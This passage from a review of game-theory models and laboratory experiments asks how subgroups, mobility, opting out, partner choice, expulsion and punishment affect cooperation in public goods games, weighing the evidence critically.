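In Glance and Huberman's tree model, three cooperating neighbours can eventually lead all 27 members of a group to cooperate. The nested experiments give little sign of such a spread. In Fellner and Lünser's game, cooperation shifted from the whole group to the subgroups. Players gave more locally and less globally when members of their subgroup had given more to the local good in earlier rounds. This is partly because a point given to one good is not available for the other, but the pattern is still far from the model's, in which success among neighbours draws people into wider cooperation.

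The experiments do not test the tree model directly, because local contributions in the nested games benefit only the subgroup, whereas in the model a contribution to the one shared good also helps distant members a little. Catola and colleagues mention designs that match the model more closely, with one good whose benefits spill over from the subgroup to the whole group.

The payoffs also give subgroups little reason to contribute to the global good. A subgroup of M members gets back M × α from a token in its local good and M × β from a token in the global good, so it earns more from the local good whenever α is larger than β, however much the global good returns to the whole group. In the linear games of Fellner and Lünser, Gallier and colleagues, and Catola and colleagues, the global MPCR was never higher than the local one. Members who persuaded one another to do what was best for their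 subgroup would therefore have chosen the local good or been indifferent between the two.

In the linear games, small units are therefore more likely to strengthen the larger group if the global good returns at least as much to each member as the local one. It also helps if members can see what people in other subgroups contribute or can respond to them individually, and if they already think of the whole as their group. Small units are likely to compete with the larger group when the local good returns more to each member and only local contributions are visible, as in Fellner and Lünser's game.

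### Where groups break apart

A larger group can also split along the boundaries between its subgroups. Hart and Van Vugt call a group's split into new groups a fission, and they compare subgroup boundaries to geological fault lines. They tested two versions of this idea. In the strong version, subgroups make a group more likely to split when there is conflict. In the weak version, conflict causes the split and the subgroups only determine who leaves with whom.

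In the first study, 92 postgraduates imagined sharing a house with five other students. Some read that everyone got along, and others read that certain housemates were noisy and avoided the cleaning. The housemates were either all postgraduates or two postgraduates and three undergraduates. When there was conflict, 89% of participants wanted to move out with some of the others, compared with 23% when everyone got along. Mixing undergraduates with postgraduates made no difference to this choice. But when participants had to pick two people to leave with, 80% of those in the mixed house chose the two postgraduates. In the all-postgraduate house, 14% chose the same two names, close to the 10% expected by chance.

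The second study used a game for money instead of an imagined house. In each of six rounds, members of a group of six could keep £3 or invest it, and everyone got £5 if at least four invested. The experimenters used fake questionnaire results to tell each of the 104 students that they were similar either to all the other members or to only two of them. They also faked the game's results, so that the group appeared to succeed in either two or four of the six rounds. When it mostly failed, 52% wanted to split into groups of three, compared with 10% when it mostly succeeded. Students who trusted the others less were more likely to want a split. Subgroups again had no detectable effect on the wish to split, but they strongly affected the choice of partners. In groups with subgroups, 84% of students chose the two similar members, compared with 8% in groups without subgroups.

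A third study, with 46 students, tested the strong version under more favourable conditions by revealing who had invested. The two similar members invested in four rounds out of six, and the three dissimilar ones refused in four out of six. Even then, students who saw a subgroup boundary were no more likely to want a split than those who did not. With a boundary, 70% chose the two investors as partners, compared with 22% without one. The results favour the weak version, although 46 students are too few to rule out a modest effect of subgroups on the wish to split.

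After the choice, the students in the third study played three more rounds in groups of three, where two investors were enough. They invested 85% of the time, up from 63%. Hart and Van Vugt take this as a sign that splitting can solve a free-rider problem, but every student got a smaller group, a fresh start and the partners they had picked, and no group of six continued for comparison. Contributions also recovered when Andreoni restarted his game without changing the group size, so the fresh start alone could account for some of the increase.

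## Why might moving between groups protect cooperation?

When the groups in Hart and Van Vugt's studies were failing, many members wanted to split them up. Glance and Huberman thought such movement could rescue cooperation. In their model, a fixed structure can collapse into general defection even if it is divided into small units, but members who can move may rearrange a failing structure into one that works. Fluidity is their term for how easily members can move between units, as when an employee changes departments, or break away to start a new one. An obvious objection is that free-riders can move too.

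### Sixteen people who can move

In the fluid model, members still reconsider their choices at random moments, but each time they reconsider either whether to cooperate or whether to move. When considering a move, they pick another member's position at random and compare the long-term payoff they expect there with what they expect if they stay, assuming they keep cooperating or defecting as they do now. They move only if the expected gain exceeds a certain percentage, the moving barrier, which can represent either the cost of moving or a dislike of risk. If they expect less in both places than the break-away threshold, a set share of the highest possible payoff, they leave to form a unit of one. Someone who is still alone at a later decision can move a further level away.

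Glance and Huberman simulated 16 people who began in four clusters of four, all defecting. Contributing cost 1 and produced a benefit of 2.5. Members looked 4.75 time steps ahead, and 10% of their choices went wrong by accident. The moving barrier was 15% and the break-away threshold was 45%.

The size of a cluster determines how much cooperation its members must see before they cooperate. The table assumes that people in other clusters are one level away and each count as a quarter of a person.

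| People in the cluster | Rescaled size for its members | Cooperation they must see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | 32% |
| 2 | 5.5 | 42% |
| 4 | 7 | 63% |
| 6 | 8.5 | 84% |
| 8 | 10 | Impossible |

At the start, everyone does so badly that nearly all break away. Once alone, each person needs to see only 32% cooperation before cooperating, instead of 63%. Accidental contributions reach the required level in about one observation in 50, compared with one in 28,000 in the clusters of four. Each person who starts to cooperate makes it easier for the next, and soon all 16 are cooperating.

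Misjudgements then lead some of them to move, usually to wherever they think cooperation is highest, so clusters form again. A cooperating cluster of four is fairly safe, since accidents make its members see too little cooperation in only about 1% of observations. In a cluster of six, this happens in about 21%. Eventually one cluster grows too large and its members start to defect. Others move away to escape the defectors, more and more people break away on their own, and the cycle begins again. Over many runs, Glance and Huberman found long periods of cooperation separated by short bursts of defection.

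A fixed structure of 16 separate individuals would also have a threshold of 32%, so it could support as much cooperation as movement does. But with movement, nobody has to design the structure in advance, and when cooperation collapses, people scatter, which restores it.

Some of the recovery may also happen because moving away makes the dilemma milder. If the discount for distance applies to benefits, a member of a cluster of four gets back 0.36 from each token they contribute, and someone living alone gets back 0.53. A person two levels away from everyone else would get back 1.29, and so would gain by contributing whatever the others did. A good such as a stable climate reaches everyone equally, so moving away would not change a person's return from contributing to it.

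### Cooperating, but alone

In Glance and Huberman's model, members cooperated most when breaking away was easy and moving between clusters was hard. Easy exit lets people abandon a failing cluster, and a high barrier to moving stops clusters from growing too large. The only barrier is that a move must promise a large gain, since nobody can turn a newcomer away. Glance and Huberman call the result "cooperating dis-organizations", in which everyone contributes but hardly anyone works with anyone else.

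To allow for the value of working together, they made the benefit of a contribution depend on how clustered the group was:

benefit = b × e^(−(best size − average rescaled size)²/n²).

The model sets the best rescaled size at 10, which 16 people reach by forming two clusters of eight. If all 16 live alone, their rescaled size is 4.75 and the benefit of a contribution falls from 2.5 to about 2.24. If everyone cooperates, each person then gains 1.24 per time step instead of 1.50, or 83% as much.

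Scattered people earn less than people in two clusters of eight that always cooperate, but more than people in two such clusters that cooperate less than about 83% of the time. Members in this simulation looked 8 time steps ahead. With that horizon, people in clusters of eight must see 63% cooperation before they cooperate themselves, which makes defection the more stable state. Scattered people need to see only about 19%.

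Total payoffs, averaged over thousands of time steps, were highest at intermediate levels of fluidity. Groups with too little fluidity could not recover from defection, while those with too much lost the benefits of clustering. The most productive groups did not always cooperate the most. These results depend on the assumption that people produce more in large clusters. If people worked best alone, easy exit and a high moving barrier would maximise output as well as cooperation. Glance and Huberman did not try to determine how much clustering suits a real organisation.

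### Staying out of the game

People can also make groups smaller by refusing to take part. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002), in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, modelled a large population of cooperators, defectors and "loners". A few people at a time are picked at random and offered a public goods game. Cooperators pay 1 into the pot, defectors join without paying, and loners decline and receive a small fixed income instead.

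In one example, five people receive each invitation, the multiplier is 3 and a loner earns 1. Each contributor gets back 3 divided by the number of players from their own token. That is 0.6 with five players, so contributing loses them money, but 1.5 with two players, so contributing makes them money. In general, the dilemma disappears when the multiplier exceeds the number of people who play.

This produces a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. When most people cooperate, defectors earn more than cooperators. As defectors spread, people come to earn more by staying out than by defecting. If a fifth of the population cooperates and the rest defect, a defector expects to earn 0.48, which is less than a loner earns. Once many people stay out, the games are small. By the paper's formula, cooperators earn more than defectors on average when more than about 46% of the population stays out. At 80%,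 more than two thirds of the games have only two players, and cooperators earn about 0.2 more.

Defectors still earn more than the cooperators in their own group, but cooperators can earn more on average across groups because they are more often grouped with other cooperators. Hauert and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of ten and a multiplier of 5. In a group with eight cooperators, each cooperator earns 3 and each defector 4. In a group with two cooperators, they earn 0 and 1. Across the two groups, cooperators average 2.4 and defectors 1.6.

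Cooperation survives in this model even though players are anonymous, remember nothing and never meet the same group on purpose. But in a well-mixed population with a multiplier above 2, the cycle leaves each type earning the same as a loner in the long run, so people do no better than if the public good had never existed. Results are better on a grid where people play with their neighbours. There, with a loner's income of 1, cooperators survive whenever the multiplier is above 2, compared with about 3.9 if everyone has to play. Above about 4.2, loners die out and cooperators do well without them. EvoLudo's *Volunteering in Public Goods games*, a web page about the model, reports that a 2003 laboratory experiment confirmed the cycles.

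The mechanism works only if loners, the people who opt out, also give up the good. This is true of a joint business venture, where someone who stays out gets none of the profits. It is not true of clean air, because someone who doesn't help clean the air still breathes it and is therefore a free-rider.

### Leaving uncooperative partners

Loners decide in advance to avoid everyone. A more selective rule, called Walk Away, is to join a group and leave if the others do not cooperate. *Principles of cooperation across systems* (Aktipis, 2015) reviews two models of this rule.

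In the 2004 model, individuals move around a space and play a repeated prisoner's dilemma when they meet. Those who follow Walk Away cooperate, and leave if their partner defects. They need no memory and cannot recognise defectors in advance. They outperformed every other strategy in the simulation, including tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last choice. Aktipis adds in *How to Walk Away* that Walk Away could take over a population of exploiters from fewer initial cooperators than tit-for-tat needed. Pairs of cooperators stay together while pairs that include an exploiter break up, so exploiters spend more time alone.

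A later model by Aktipis applied the rule to public goods. Individuals left any group with too few cooperators and wandered until they found another. Cooperators did better than defectors under most of the conditions tested, as long as they did not stay in groups where more than half the members defected. Migrating defectors dominated at first, but larger, more stable groups of cooperators later replaced them.

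Leaving a group is less targeted than leaving a partner, because a member who leaves to escape one free-rider also takes a contribution away from the remaining cooperators. Withholding contributions has much the same effect, but a member who leaves can cooperate again in another group, and the other cooperators can follow.

In *Cooperation in Evolving Social Networks*, Hanaki, Peterhansl and colleagues (2007) let players choose their partners one at a time. Each player plays a prisoner's dilemma with all their current partners and must either cooperate with all of them or defect against all of them. Players sometimes copy whichever partner earned the most. They can drop a partner without permission, but both sides must agree to a new link. Players also give up some of their payoff to maintain each link.

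Cooperation was low in populations of 100 and rose with size, levelling off at around 1,000. Monitoring does not get harder as the population grows, because players watch only their own partners. The result also depends on links being costly. In 10,000 simulations of 1,000 players with randomly chosen settings, average cooperation was 37% when link costs were high and 19% when they were low. When link costs are low, a defector can earn a lot from many partners, who may start copying the defector before they cut the link.

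In this model, nobody shares a good with the whole population, so the usual problem with large groups doesn't arise. Like Jia and colleagues' grid experiment, the model consists of many two-person games, so its result may not apply to goods from which no one can be excluded.

Movement may help even if people do not choose where to go. Miszczak (2025), in *Cooperation in public goods game on square lattices*, simulated players on a grid, some of whom were "roaming" and often replaced their group of partners with a new random selection. When the new partners could come from the whole population, a small share of roaming players lowered the multiplier that cooperators needed to dominate. Cooperation was higher with 10% roaming than with none, but with 40% it rose more slowly with the multiplier than if nobody roamed. When the new partners could come only from immediate neighbours, roaming made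 little difference or hindered cooperation compared with no roaming, so mobility does not always help.

*Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics* describes simulations in which groups repeatedly merge and split. Cooperation evolved even though individuals had no information about one another and no preference for particular groups. It evolved because movement sorted individuals into groups with different shares of cooperators, which is also how walking away works.

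### Free-riders can leave too

The biologists Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar argued in 1993 that mobility restricts cooperation. In Gibbons's (2016) summary, free-riders who always defect can move quickly between clusters of cooperators, exploiting each one and leaving before their partners respond.

Whether a free-rider gains by exploiting one partner after another depends on how long it takes to find the next one. Suppose each cooperator gives up 1 point to give a partner 3, so two cooperators each earn 2 per round. Nearly everyone cooperates and leaves anyone who defects. Pairs of cooperators stay together for ten rounds, and then both must search for new partners. A free-rider earns 3 from each partner and then has to search again.

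| Rounds needed to find a partner | Cooperator's average earnings per round | Free-rider's average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.00 |

Free-riding does better than cooperating if a new partner is always available, but worse if finding one takes one round. If cooperative partnerships lasted only two rounds, however, a cooperator who needed one round to find a new partner would average 1.33 per round, and the free-rider would again do better.

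This helps explain why Aktipis disagreed with Enquist and Leimar. According to Aktipis, defectors did better than cooperators in both models only when searching carried only a small penalty. But Enquist and Leimar's pairs had to separate after a maximum time, while pairs in the Walk Away model stayed together until one partner left or something disrupted them. Enquist and Leimar concluded that cooperation among mobile organisms needs some further defence against free-riders, while Aktipis concluded that leaving can itself be the defence.

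Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2024), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, found support for both sides. In their model, players can end a partnership after any round and know nothing about a new partner's past. If everybody cooperated from the first round, anyone could gain by defecting, leaving and doing the same to the next partner, so full cooperation cannot be an equilibrium. One solution is to start each partnership with a trust-building phase, in which both partners defect for a set number of rounds before they cooperate.

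Suppose the benefit is again 3 and each partnership has a 20% chance of ending after every round. With one opening round of defection, loyal partners earn an average of 1.6 per round, compared with 1.33 for someone who waits out that round, defects once and leaves. With a benefit of 1.5, the opening phase has to last four rounds to deter this, and loyal partners earn only about 0.2 per round, compared with 0.5 under constant cooperation. The possibility of escape therefore lowers loyal players' earnings even when nobody uses it.

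In simulations, the option to leave raised cooperation by 42% on average and did not lower it at any combination of benefit and continuation probability that Graser and colleagues tried. They caution that the percentage depends on the range of benefits they chose. Cooperators who left defectors tended to end up with one another, while defectors looking for partners increasingly met other defectors. Staying to punish a defector was better than leaving only if defectors were so common that they were already taking over.

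These calculations concern pairs, and exploiting a group may be easier because a free-rider can benefit from several contributors at once. When everyone can move towards higher payoffs, free-riders follow the contributors. Suarez, Suthaharan and colleagues simulated such a population in *Evolution of Cooperation in Mobile Populations* (2015). Each cooperator benefited everybody nearby, and less mobility and smaller neighbourhoods favoured cooperators. In Ichinose, Saito and Suzuki's *Collective Chasing Behavior between Cooperators and Defectors in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), cooperation survived, with defectors continually chasing cooperators across a grid. The laboratory study *Mobility and Cooperation* reports a similar pursuit among people.

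### Information, entry and size

Glance and Huberman acknowledge that their model applies only where members can see the world as the person whose place they are considering sees it. This information would help cooperators find one another, but defectors would use it to find the same clusters of cooperators. The Walk Away strategy avoids this problem because its followers react only to their present group, but they then have to search blindly.

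Better information about potential partners reduced cooperation in Hanaki and colleagues' simulations. Players could meet either strangers, about whom they knew nothing, or friends of friends, whose latest choice they learned from the shared friend. When links were expensive, cooperation was about 11 percentage points lower if players always met friends of friends than if they always met strangers. Part of the reduction came from the information and part from the closed circles that formed. Hanaki and colleagues argue that cooperation depends on recruiting new cooperators as well as protecting existing ones. A closed circle protects its members but gives defectors outside it fewer chances to meet a successful cooperator and copy them.

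The models also differ in who can refuse a newcomer and in what happens to group size.

| Model | Cost of moving | Who can refuse a newcomer | What happens to group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glance and Huberman | The expected gain must pass a barrier | Nobody | Clusters grow until cooperation fails |
| Hauert and colleagues | Loners give up the public good | Nobody | Groups shrink when many stay out |
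| Aktipis, group model | Time spent searching | Nobody | Cooperative groups grow and last |
| Hanaki and colleagues | Each link has a running cost | The proposed partner | Costs limit the number of partners |
| Miszczak | None | Nobody | Roaming players get new random partners |

Refusing entry matters most when a good is rival. Suppose five cooperators each contribute 1 to a pot that multiplies the total by 2.5 and splits the result equally, so each gains 1.50. If one free-rider joins, the free-rider gains 2.08 and each cooperator gains 1.08. With five free-riders, those gains fall to 1.25 and 0.25. Once eight have joined, the cooperators are worse off than if they had never contributed. Free-riders from groups where nobody contributes would still have reason to join, since they would receive 0.96.

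Admitting only cooperators would prevent this loss, but not every problem of growth. With ten cooperators, each would still gain 1.50 but would get back only 0.25 from their own token instead of 0.50, so defecting would be more tempting. Glance and Huberman's clusters also fail this way, because people who all want to cooperate can make a group too large by joining it.

If the good is non-rival and the marginal per capita return (MPCR) stays at 0.50, the five cooperators will still gain 1.50 each however many free-riders join. The newcomers can do harm only if the cooperators give less because the share of contributors has fallen.

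## What happens when people can choose, leave or be shut out of groups?

Freedom to move does little for cooperators if free-riders can follow them into any group. When members can refuse newcomers, expel free-riders or fine them, contributions often exceed 80%. Much of this cooperation depends on the threat of expulsion, and contributions drop sharply once members can no longer expel anyone. Most of these experiments involve populations of 9 to 17 people, so it is unclear whether the same rules would work among hundreds.

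### When nobody can refuse a newcomer

In *Mobility and Cooperation*, an experiment from 1999, Karl-Martin Ehrhart and Claudia Keser let 90 students in Karlsruhe move between groups. The students played 30 rounds in populations of nine, which began as three groups of three, and each student received 10 tokens per round. From the second round on, they could stay, join another group or start a new one. Any move cost 5 tokens, half of what a player received each round. Players could see the size and average contribution of every group, and nobody could turn a newcomer away.

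The good was partly rival, so the MPCR fell from 0.65 in a pair to 0.33 in a group of nine, while the group multiplier rose from 1.3 to 3. The nine would therefore have done best by staying together and contributing everything, which paid each of them 30 units per round, compared with 10 if nobody contributed.

The groups never stabilized. Those with high contributions attracted new members, then contributions fell and people left. Each population of nine players made about 41 moves between groups over 30 rounds, and all nine were in the same group in only about 7 of those rounds. Players contributed 52% of their tokens on average. Cooperative and uncooperative players moved about equally often, but cooperators tended to leave large groups for small ones, while free-riders joined groups that had already grown.

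Free-riders followed because joining contributors paid more, even after the moving cost. If four people contribute everything, they earn 22 units each. A free-rider who joins them earns 30, or 25 after the moving cost, compared with 10 in a group where nobody contributes. The four contributors then drop to 20 each, whereas a fifth contributor would have raised them to 25. The moving cost was therefore far too low to work like the high barrier that Glance and Huberman recommend.

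Escaping was expensive for cooperators. Players started 32 new groups, and in 21 of them the founder contributed everything while still alone. This cost the founder 3 units on top of the 5 for moving and benefited nobody. Ehrhart and Keser interpret these contributions as a signal to other cooperators, who could see each group's average.

Cooperators may also leave because they dislike free-riders, even when the free-riders who join them do not reduce their earnings. *Group formation and cooperation in social dilemmas* (Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc, 2019), a survey of 62 papers, describes an experiment by Andrea Robbett in which some players benefited more from the public good than others. The high-benefit players contributed more and moved away from the low-benefit players, who followed them. Crowding accounted for only about half of this movement, and the rest continued when the good was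 non-rival and the followers did no direct harm.

Even when groups can't refuse anyone, cooperators can protect themselves if membership has a cost that free-riders are unwilling to pay. In an experiment by Brekke and colleagues, reviewed by Guido and colleagues, people chose between groups that paid each member a bonus and groups that gave the bonus to the Red Cross. Those who had contributed more in an earlier game tended to choose the charity groups, where contributions stayed high, while contributions in the other groups declined as usual. When the experimenters removed the donation, few people chose the former charity groups, and cooperation collapsed.

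People can also decline to play, like the loners in Hauert and colleagues' model. The evidence on whether this option helps is mixed. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma by Orbell and Dawes, players earned more when they could opt out, because defectors expected their partners to defect too and so opted out more often than cooperators. But in a 20-round, five-person public goods game by Boun My and Chalvignac, the option to sit out had little effect on average contributions.

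### When members decide who joins

Another rule is to let people choose one another. In *Voluntary Association in Public Goods Experiments* (Page, Putterman and Unel, 2005), participants regularly ranked one another as possible partners, and the experimenters formed new groups from the rankings. The group formed first contributed the most, and each later group contributed less than the one before. Contributions and earnings were higher than in fixed groups. Selfish players also had a reason to contribute, since a good record led to better partners. Page and colleagues compared behaviour in the middle and at the end of the game, and concluded that most participants were conditional cooperators and a minority cared only about money. They attribute the success of the process to a balance between the chances to enter and to leave.

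In *Endogenous Group Formation*, Ahn, Isaac and Salmon (2008) compared three rules for changing groups. Twelve people played for 20 periods and could ask to change groups before each one. Under the first rule, they could enter and leave any group freely. Under the second, they could leave freely but needed a majority vote of the new group to enter. Under the third, they could enter freely but needed their current group's permission to leave. Voters saw the applicant's last five contributions.

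Contributions were highest when members controlled entry. People whom a group had rejected contributed more until a group accepted them. Control over exit lowered contributions, because members tended to vote against letting high contributors leave, and those people then contributed less in retaliation.

Restricting entry nevertheless reduced earnings, because the groups stayed small and the good was non-rival. In this game, even a selfish player did best by contributing 3 tokens, so a group that turned away a free-rider lost those tokens and gained nothing directly. Restricting entry could raise earnings only by getting applicants to contribute more, and that effect was too small to make up for the smaller groups.

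In *Coming and going* (Ahn, Isaac and Salmon, 2009), the same team made the good partly rival, so that each added member reduced the others' benefit from it. Members of groups with restricted entry now contributed more than members of equally large groups under the other rules, and their groups came closer to the best size. According to Guido and colleagues, total earnings also rose, and free-riders no longer earned more than contributors. Control over entry is therefore most useful when newcomers reduce the benefit to existing members.

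### When members can expel someone

Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman's *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (2005) studied groups of 16 students over 15 periods. Each student received 10 experimental dollars per period, and the MPCR was 0.2. After every period but the last, members saw what each person had contributed and could vote to expel anyone. If at least half voted against someone, that person moved to a second group for the rest of the game, where members received only 5 dollars per period. Everyone who voted for a successful expulsion paid a quarter of a dollar.

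Some participants played a game without expulsion first and then one with it. Others played two games with expulsion.

| | No expulsion | Expulsion, after a game without it | Expulsion, first game | Expulsion, second game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions in period 1 | 67% | 83% | 87% | 95% |
| Contributions late in the game | Below 20% | 98% | 90–94% | 100% |
| Average number expelled, out of 16 | – | 4.5 | 2.25 | 1.25 |

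The late figures for expulsion cover the original group before the last period and exclude the people it had expelled. Average contributions were still higher than without expulsion when these people were included.

The voters expelled only the lowest contributor or the two lowest together. Votes that fell short of half also worked as warnings, since people who received more votes contributed more in the next period.

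Someone who cared only about money would not have voted to expel anyone, because the people expelled had usually just contributed something, a little over $6 on average. Each expulsion therefore cost every remaining member about $1.20 per period, and voting also carried a fee. Many people voted anyway, perhaps because free-riding annoyed them. In the final period, after the voting had ended, contributions collapsed.

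Expulsion also worked in smaller groups. Guido and colleagues describe an experiment by Maier-Rigaud and colleagues in which members of six-person groups could vote for free to expel one another. Contributions averaged about 80% to 85%, but some free-riders voted against high contributors.

### Small groups that merge

Charness and Yang let groups grow as well as shrink in *Endogenous Group Formation and Public Goods Provision* (2008), published in 2014 as *Starting small toward voluntary formation of efficient large groups in public goods*. Populations of nine students again began in three groups of three. After every three periods, people could leave, the remaining members could expel someone by majority vote, and groups or single players could merge if at least 60% of each side agreed. After 15 periods, everyone started again with a new identity. Unlike in the previous experiment, an expelled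 player could join another group later.

In the main version, larger groups were more productive: the multiplier rose from 1.46 in a group of three to 2.58 in a group of nine, although the MPCR fell from 0.49 to 0.29. In a second version, the multiplier stopped rising at 1.6, the value for a group of four. Players contributed 91% of their tokens in the main version and 84% in the second, excluding people who were alone and the last three periods of each game. In fixed groups with the same returns as the main version, contributions averaged 52% with three members, 37% with six and 22% with nine.

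Large groups formed quickly in the main version, where six of the seven populations had a group of at least seven people by the tenth period of the first game. In the second version, populations most often divided into groups of four, three and two. Only 43% of the groups with four or more members stayed intact from one vote to the next, compared with 78% in the main version. People therefore accepted larger groups mainly when these paid better.

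The experiment does not show that groups must start small, because every population started with groups of three and none started as a group of nine with the power to expel. In a study by Cinyabuguma and colleagues, groups of 16 reached nearly full contributions without starting small. Merging may help because cooperators in separate groups can find one another and combine without first breaking up their groups.

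### Choosing a group that can punish

Groups that anyone can join can sustain cooperation if members can punish newcomers. In a 2006 experiment, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach put 84 people into populations of 12 for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, every player joined either a group whose members could only contribute or one whose members could also reward and punish one another. Each punishment token cost the punisher 1 unit and took 3 from its target. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6 in both groups, whatever their size.

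Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment exactly with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. The results from five laboratories met all the criteria the team had set in advance, but those from Oxford and Warsaw did not. The table shows the original experiment and four of the repetitions. Players had 20 tokens to contribute and another 20 in the second stage.

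| | Chose punishment, first round | Chose punishment, last round | Last-round contributions, with and without punishment | Last-round earnings, with and without punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37% | 93% | 19.3 and 3.2 | 51.4 and 41.9 |
| Zurich | 60% | 97% | 19.8 and 2.0 | 50.1 and 41.2 |
| Valencia | 69% | 92% | 10.7 and 1.3 | 45.3 and 40.8 |
| Warsaw | 53% | 83% | 18.0 and 2.4 | 45.8 and 41.4 |
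| Oxford | 57% | 64% | 14.4 and 2.2 | 42.6 and 41.3 |

People who chose the group without punishment earned more at first, because free-riders there benefited from the contributions of others. As contributions fell, that advantage disappeared and players moved to the group with punishment. According to Guido and colleagues, players typically contributed more as soon as they switched, and even former free-riders became full contributors.

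Light punishment was enough to make free-riding unprofitable. With all 12 players in one group, someone who kept all 20 tokens gained about 17, which six punishment tokens from the 11 others could cancel. Members could also punish after the last round's contributions, which probably explains why contributions did not collapse at the end as they did under expulsion.

Here, each person could choose the rules individually, so people did not need the unanimous agreement that Detemple and Kosfeld's larger groups had trouble reaching. But someone must first set up the group that people move to. People also need to know what others did. In an experiment by Nicklisch and colleagues, most players chose a group without punishment when reports of others' contributions were only 50% accurate.

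### Changing partners

In other experiments, people change individual partners instead of whole groups. Earlier work, including an experiment by David Rand, Samuel Arbesman and Nicholas Christakis (2011), had found that people cooperate more when they can change partners. Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013) asked how often people should be able to do so in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*. They recruited 1,529 people online and placed them in 90 networks of about 17, where each person began with about three partners. In each of 15 rounds, players either cooperated with all their partners, paying 50 units per partner to give each one 100, or defected against all of them.

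After each round, the computer picked a fixed percentage of all the pairs in the network and let one person in each pair decide whether to make or cut the link between them. That person saw whether the other had just cooperated. The nine conditions covered the whole range of possible percentages.

Cooperation was highest when links changed at an intermediate rate. When links rarely changed, people preferred to have many partners, even if some were defectors. When links changed very often, defectors linked to cooperators faster than the cooperators could drop them, and the cooperators started to defect. Intermediate movement also worked best in Glance and Huberman's model, but for a different reason, the loss of productive clusters.

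Rapid change may have been harmful because the design let either member of a pair create a link without the other's consent, so a defector could always gain by linking to a cooperator. If both had to agree, as in Hanaki and colleagues' model, cooperators could refuse, and faster change might do less damage.

*A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation* (Zajkowski, Badman and colleagues, 2024) appears to show that cooperation rises with group size when membership can change. In the experiment, 83 people in Japan each played 180 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in groups of up to six, with one partner per round. Newcomers joined in about 10% of rounds, and in about 20% of rounds either player could end the partnership. Participants cooperated 57% of the time overall, and more often when their group was larger.

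RIKEN's *How group size affects cooperation* (2025), a press release from the institute where some of the team worked, presents this as evidence that larger groups can foster cooperation. It doesn't mention that the partners were computer programs, although the participants believed they were playing with the people in the room. The programs were more likely to leave someone who had recently defected, and newcomers became half as likely to join after a participant had defected twice in a row. Defecting therefore kept groups small, which could link size to cooperation even if size had no effect on anyone's choices. The study also had no comparison groups with fixed membership.

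The researchers concluded that size did not raise cooperation directly. In their preferred statistical model, people with more partners waited longer to meet each one again and forgot what that partner had done last. They copied the partner's last choice less often and fell back on their usual tendency, which for most was to cooperate. By this account, a group of people inclined to defect would cooperate less as it grew.

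The evidence from workplaces is more indirect. Sunway University's *From Free-Riders to Flourishing Teams* describes a study by Motoki Watabe and Daisuke Nakama of unpaid help at work, such as assisting a busy colleague. In their simulation of 100 workers, when helping benefited the helper, it declined slowly in fixed teams, where free-riders kept exploiting the same colleagues, but remained common when teams changed often. Without that benefit, helping disappeared however often teams changed. Similarly, in a survey of Japanese managers, a cooperative climate was associated with more helping only where team membership was fluid.

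The survey cannot show that changing teams caused the helping, because companies that reshuffle their teams may differ in other ways. Sunway University also recommends moderate reshuffling, but the findings it describes compare only low and high rates of change.

### Sorting, threats and changed behaviour

Higher average contributions can come from sorting cooperators together, from the threat of exclusion or from lasting changes in how individuals behave.

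Sorting people by how much they contribute does not necessarily make the population better off on its own. Suppose 16 people have 10 tokens each and play in groups of four with an MPCR of 0.4. Eight always contribute everything and eight always contribute nothing. If every group contains two of each, contributors earn 8 tokens and free-riders earn 18. If contributors play only with one another, they earn 16 and free-riders earn 10. Contributions average 5 tokens and earnings average 13 either way, so sorting only shifts earnings from free-riders to contributors.

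Sorting raises total contributions only if some people adjust what they give to what their partners give. Conditional cooperators do this, and contributions last longer when experimenters group high contributors together than when they form groups at random. Guido and colleagues found no significant difference in contributions between studies where people chose their own groups and studies where the experimenter sorted them. Cooperators were also no more likely to end up together when they chose for themselves. Who ends up in a group together therefore seems to matter more than whether people choose their groups.

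The threat of exclusion explains much of the rest. In Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment, players contributed more in the first period, before anyone had voted, and much less in the last, when nobody could vote. In Charness and Yang's second game, the share of players who contributed nothing rose from 20% to 27% to 46% over the three periods after the last vote. By contrast, contributions fell only slightly at the end of Page and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that ranking partners brought more genuine cooperators together.

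Nosenzo and Tufano (2015), in *Entry or Exit?*, tried to separate two effects of voluntary participation in a game that pairs played only once. Some players decided whether to take part before anyone contributed, which could sort cooperators together. Others could leave after contributing, which could deter free-riding. They found that the chance to leave raised contributions, while sorting through entry had little effect.

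In Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment, 52 participants played both with and without the possibility of expulsion and were never expelled. Of these, 51 contributed more when expulsion was possible, and the other contributed everything in both games. Practice cannot fully explain the difference, because newcomers who started with the expulsion game also contributed 87% in their first period.

Charness and Yang classed 39 of their 117 participants as "redeemed", meaning that they contributed little at the start of the first game and almost everything by the middle or later part of the second. Permanent expulsion might have prevented this change in behaviour. Their motives may not have changed, however, since free-riders could gain by acting like cooperators until the votes stopped.

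Experiments that classify people in advance help to tell these explanations apart. In *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017) built networks of selfish people, networks of prosocial people and networks with half of each. Being able to change partners increased cooperation only among the prosocial people. The selfish participants apparently did not learn to cooperate to attract partners, so strategic imitation seems less universal than the expulsion experiments suggest.

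### What happens to the people left out?

How much a threat matters depends on how much someone loses outside a cooperative group and whether members can impose that loss. The table gives earnings per round, calculated from each game's rules. "Outside" means alone or in a group where nobody contributes, and "inside" means in a group where the whole population contributes everything.

| Experiment | Outside | Inside | What members can do about a free-rider |
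|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrhart and Keser | 10 | 30 | Leave |
| Cinyabuguma and colleagues | 5 | 32 | Expel permanently |
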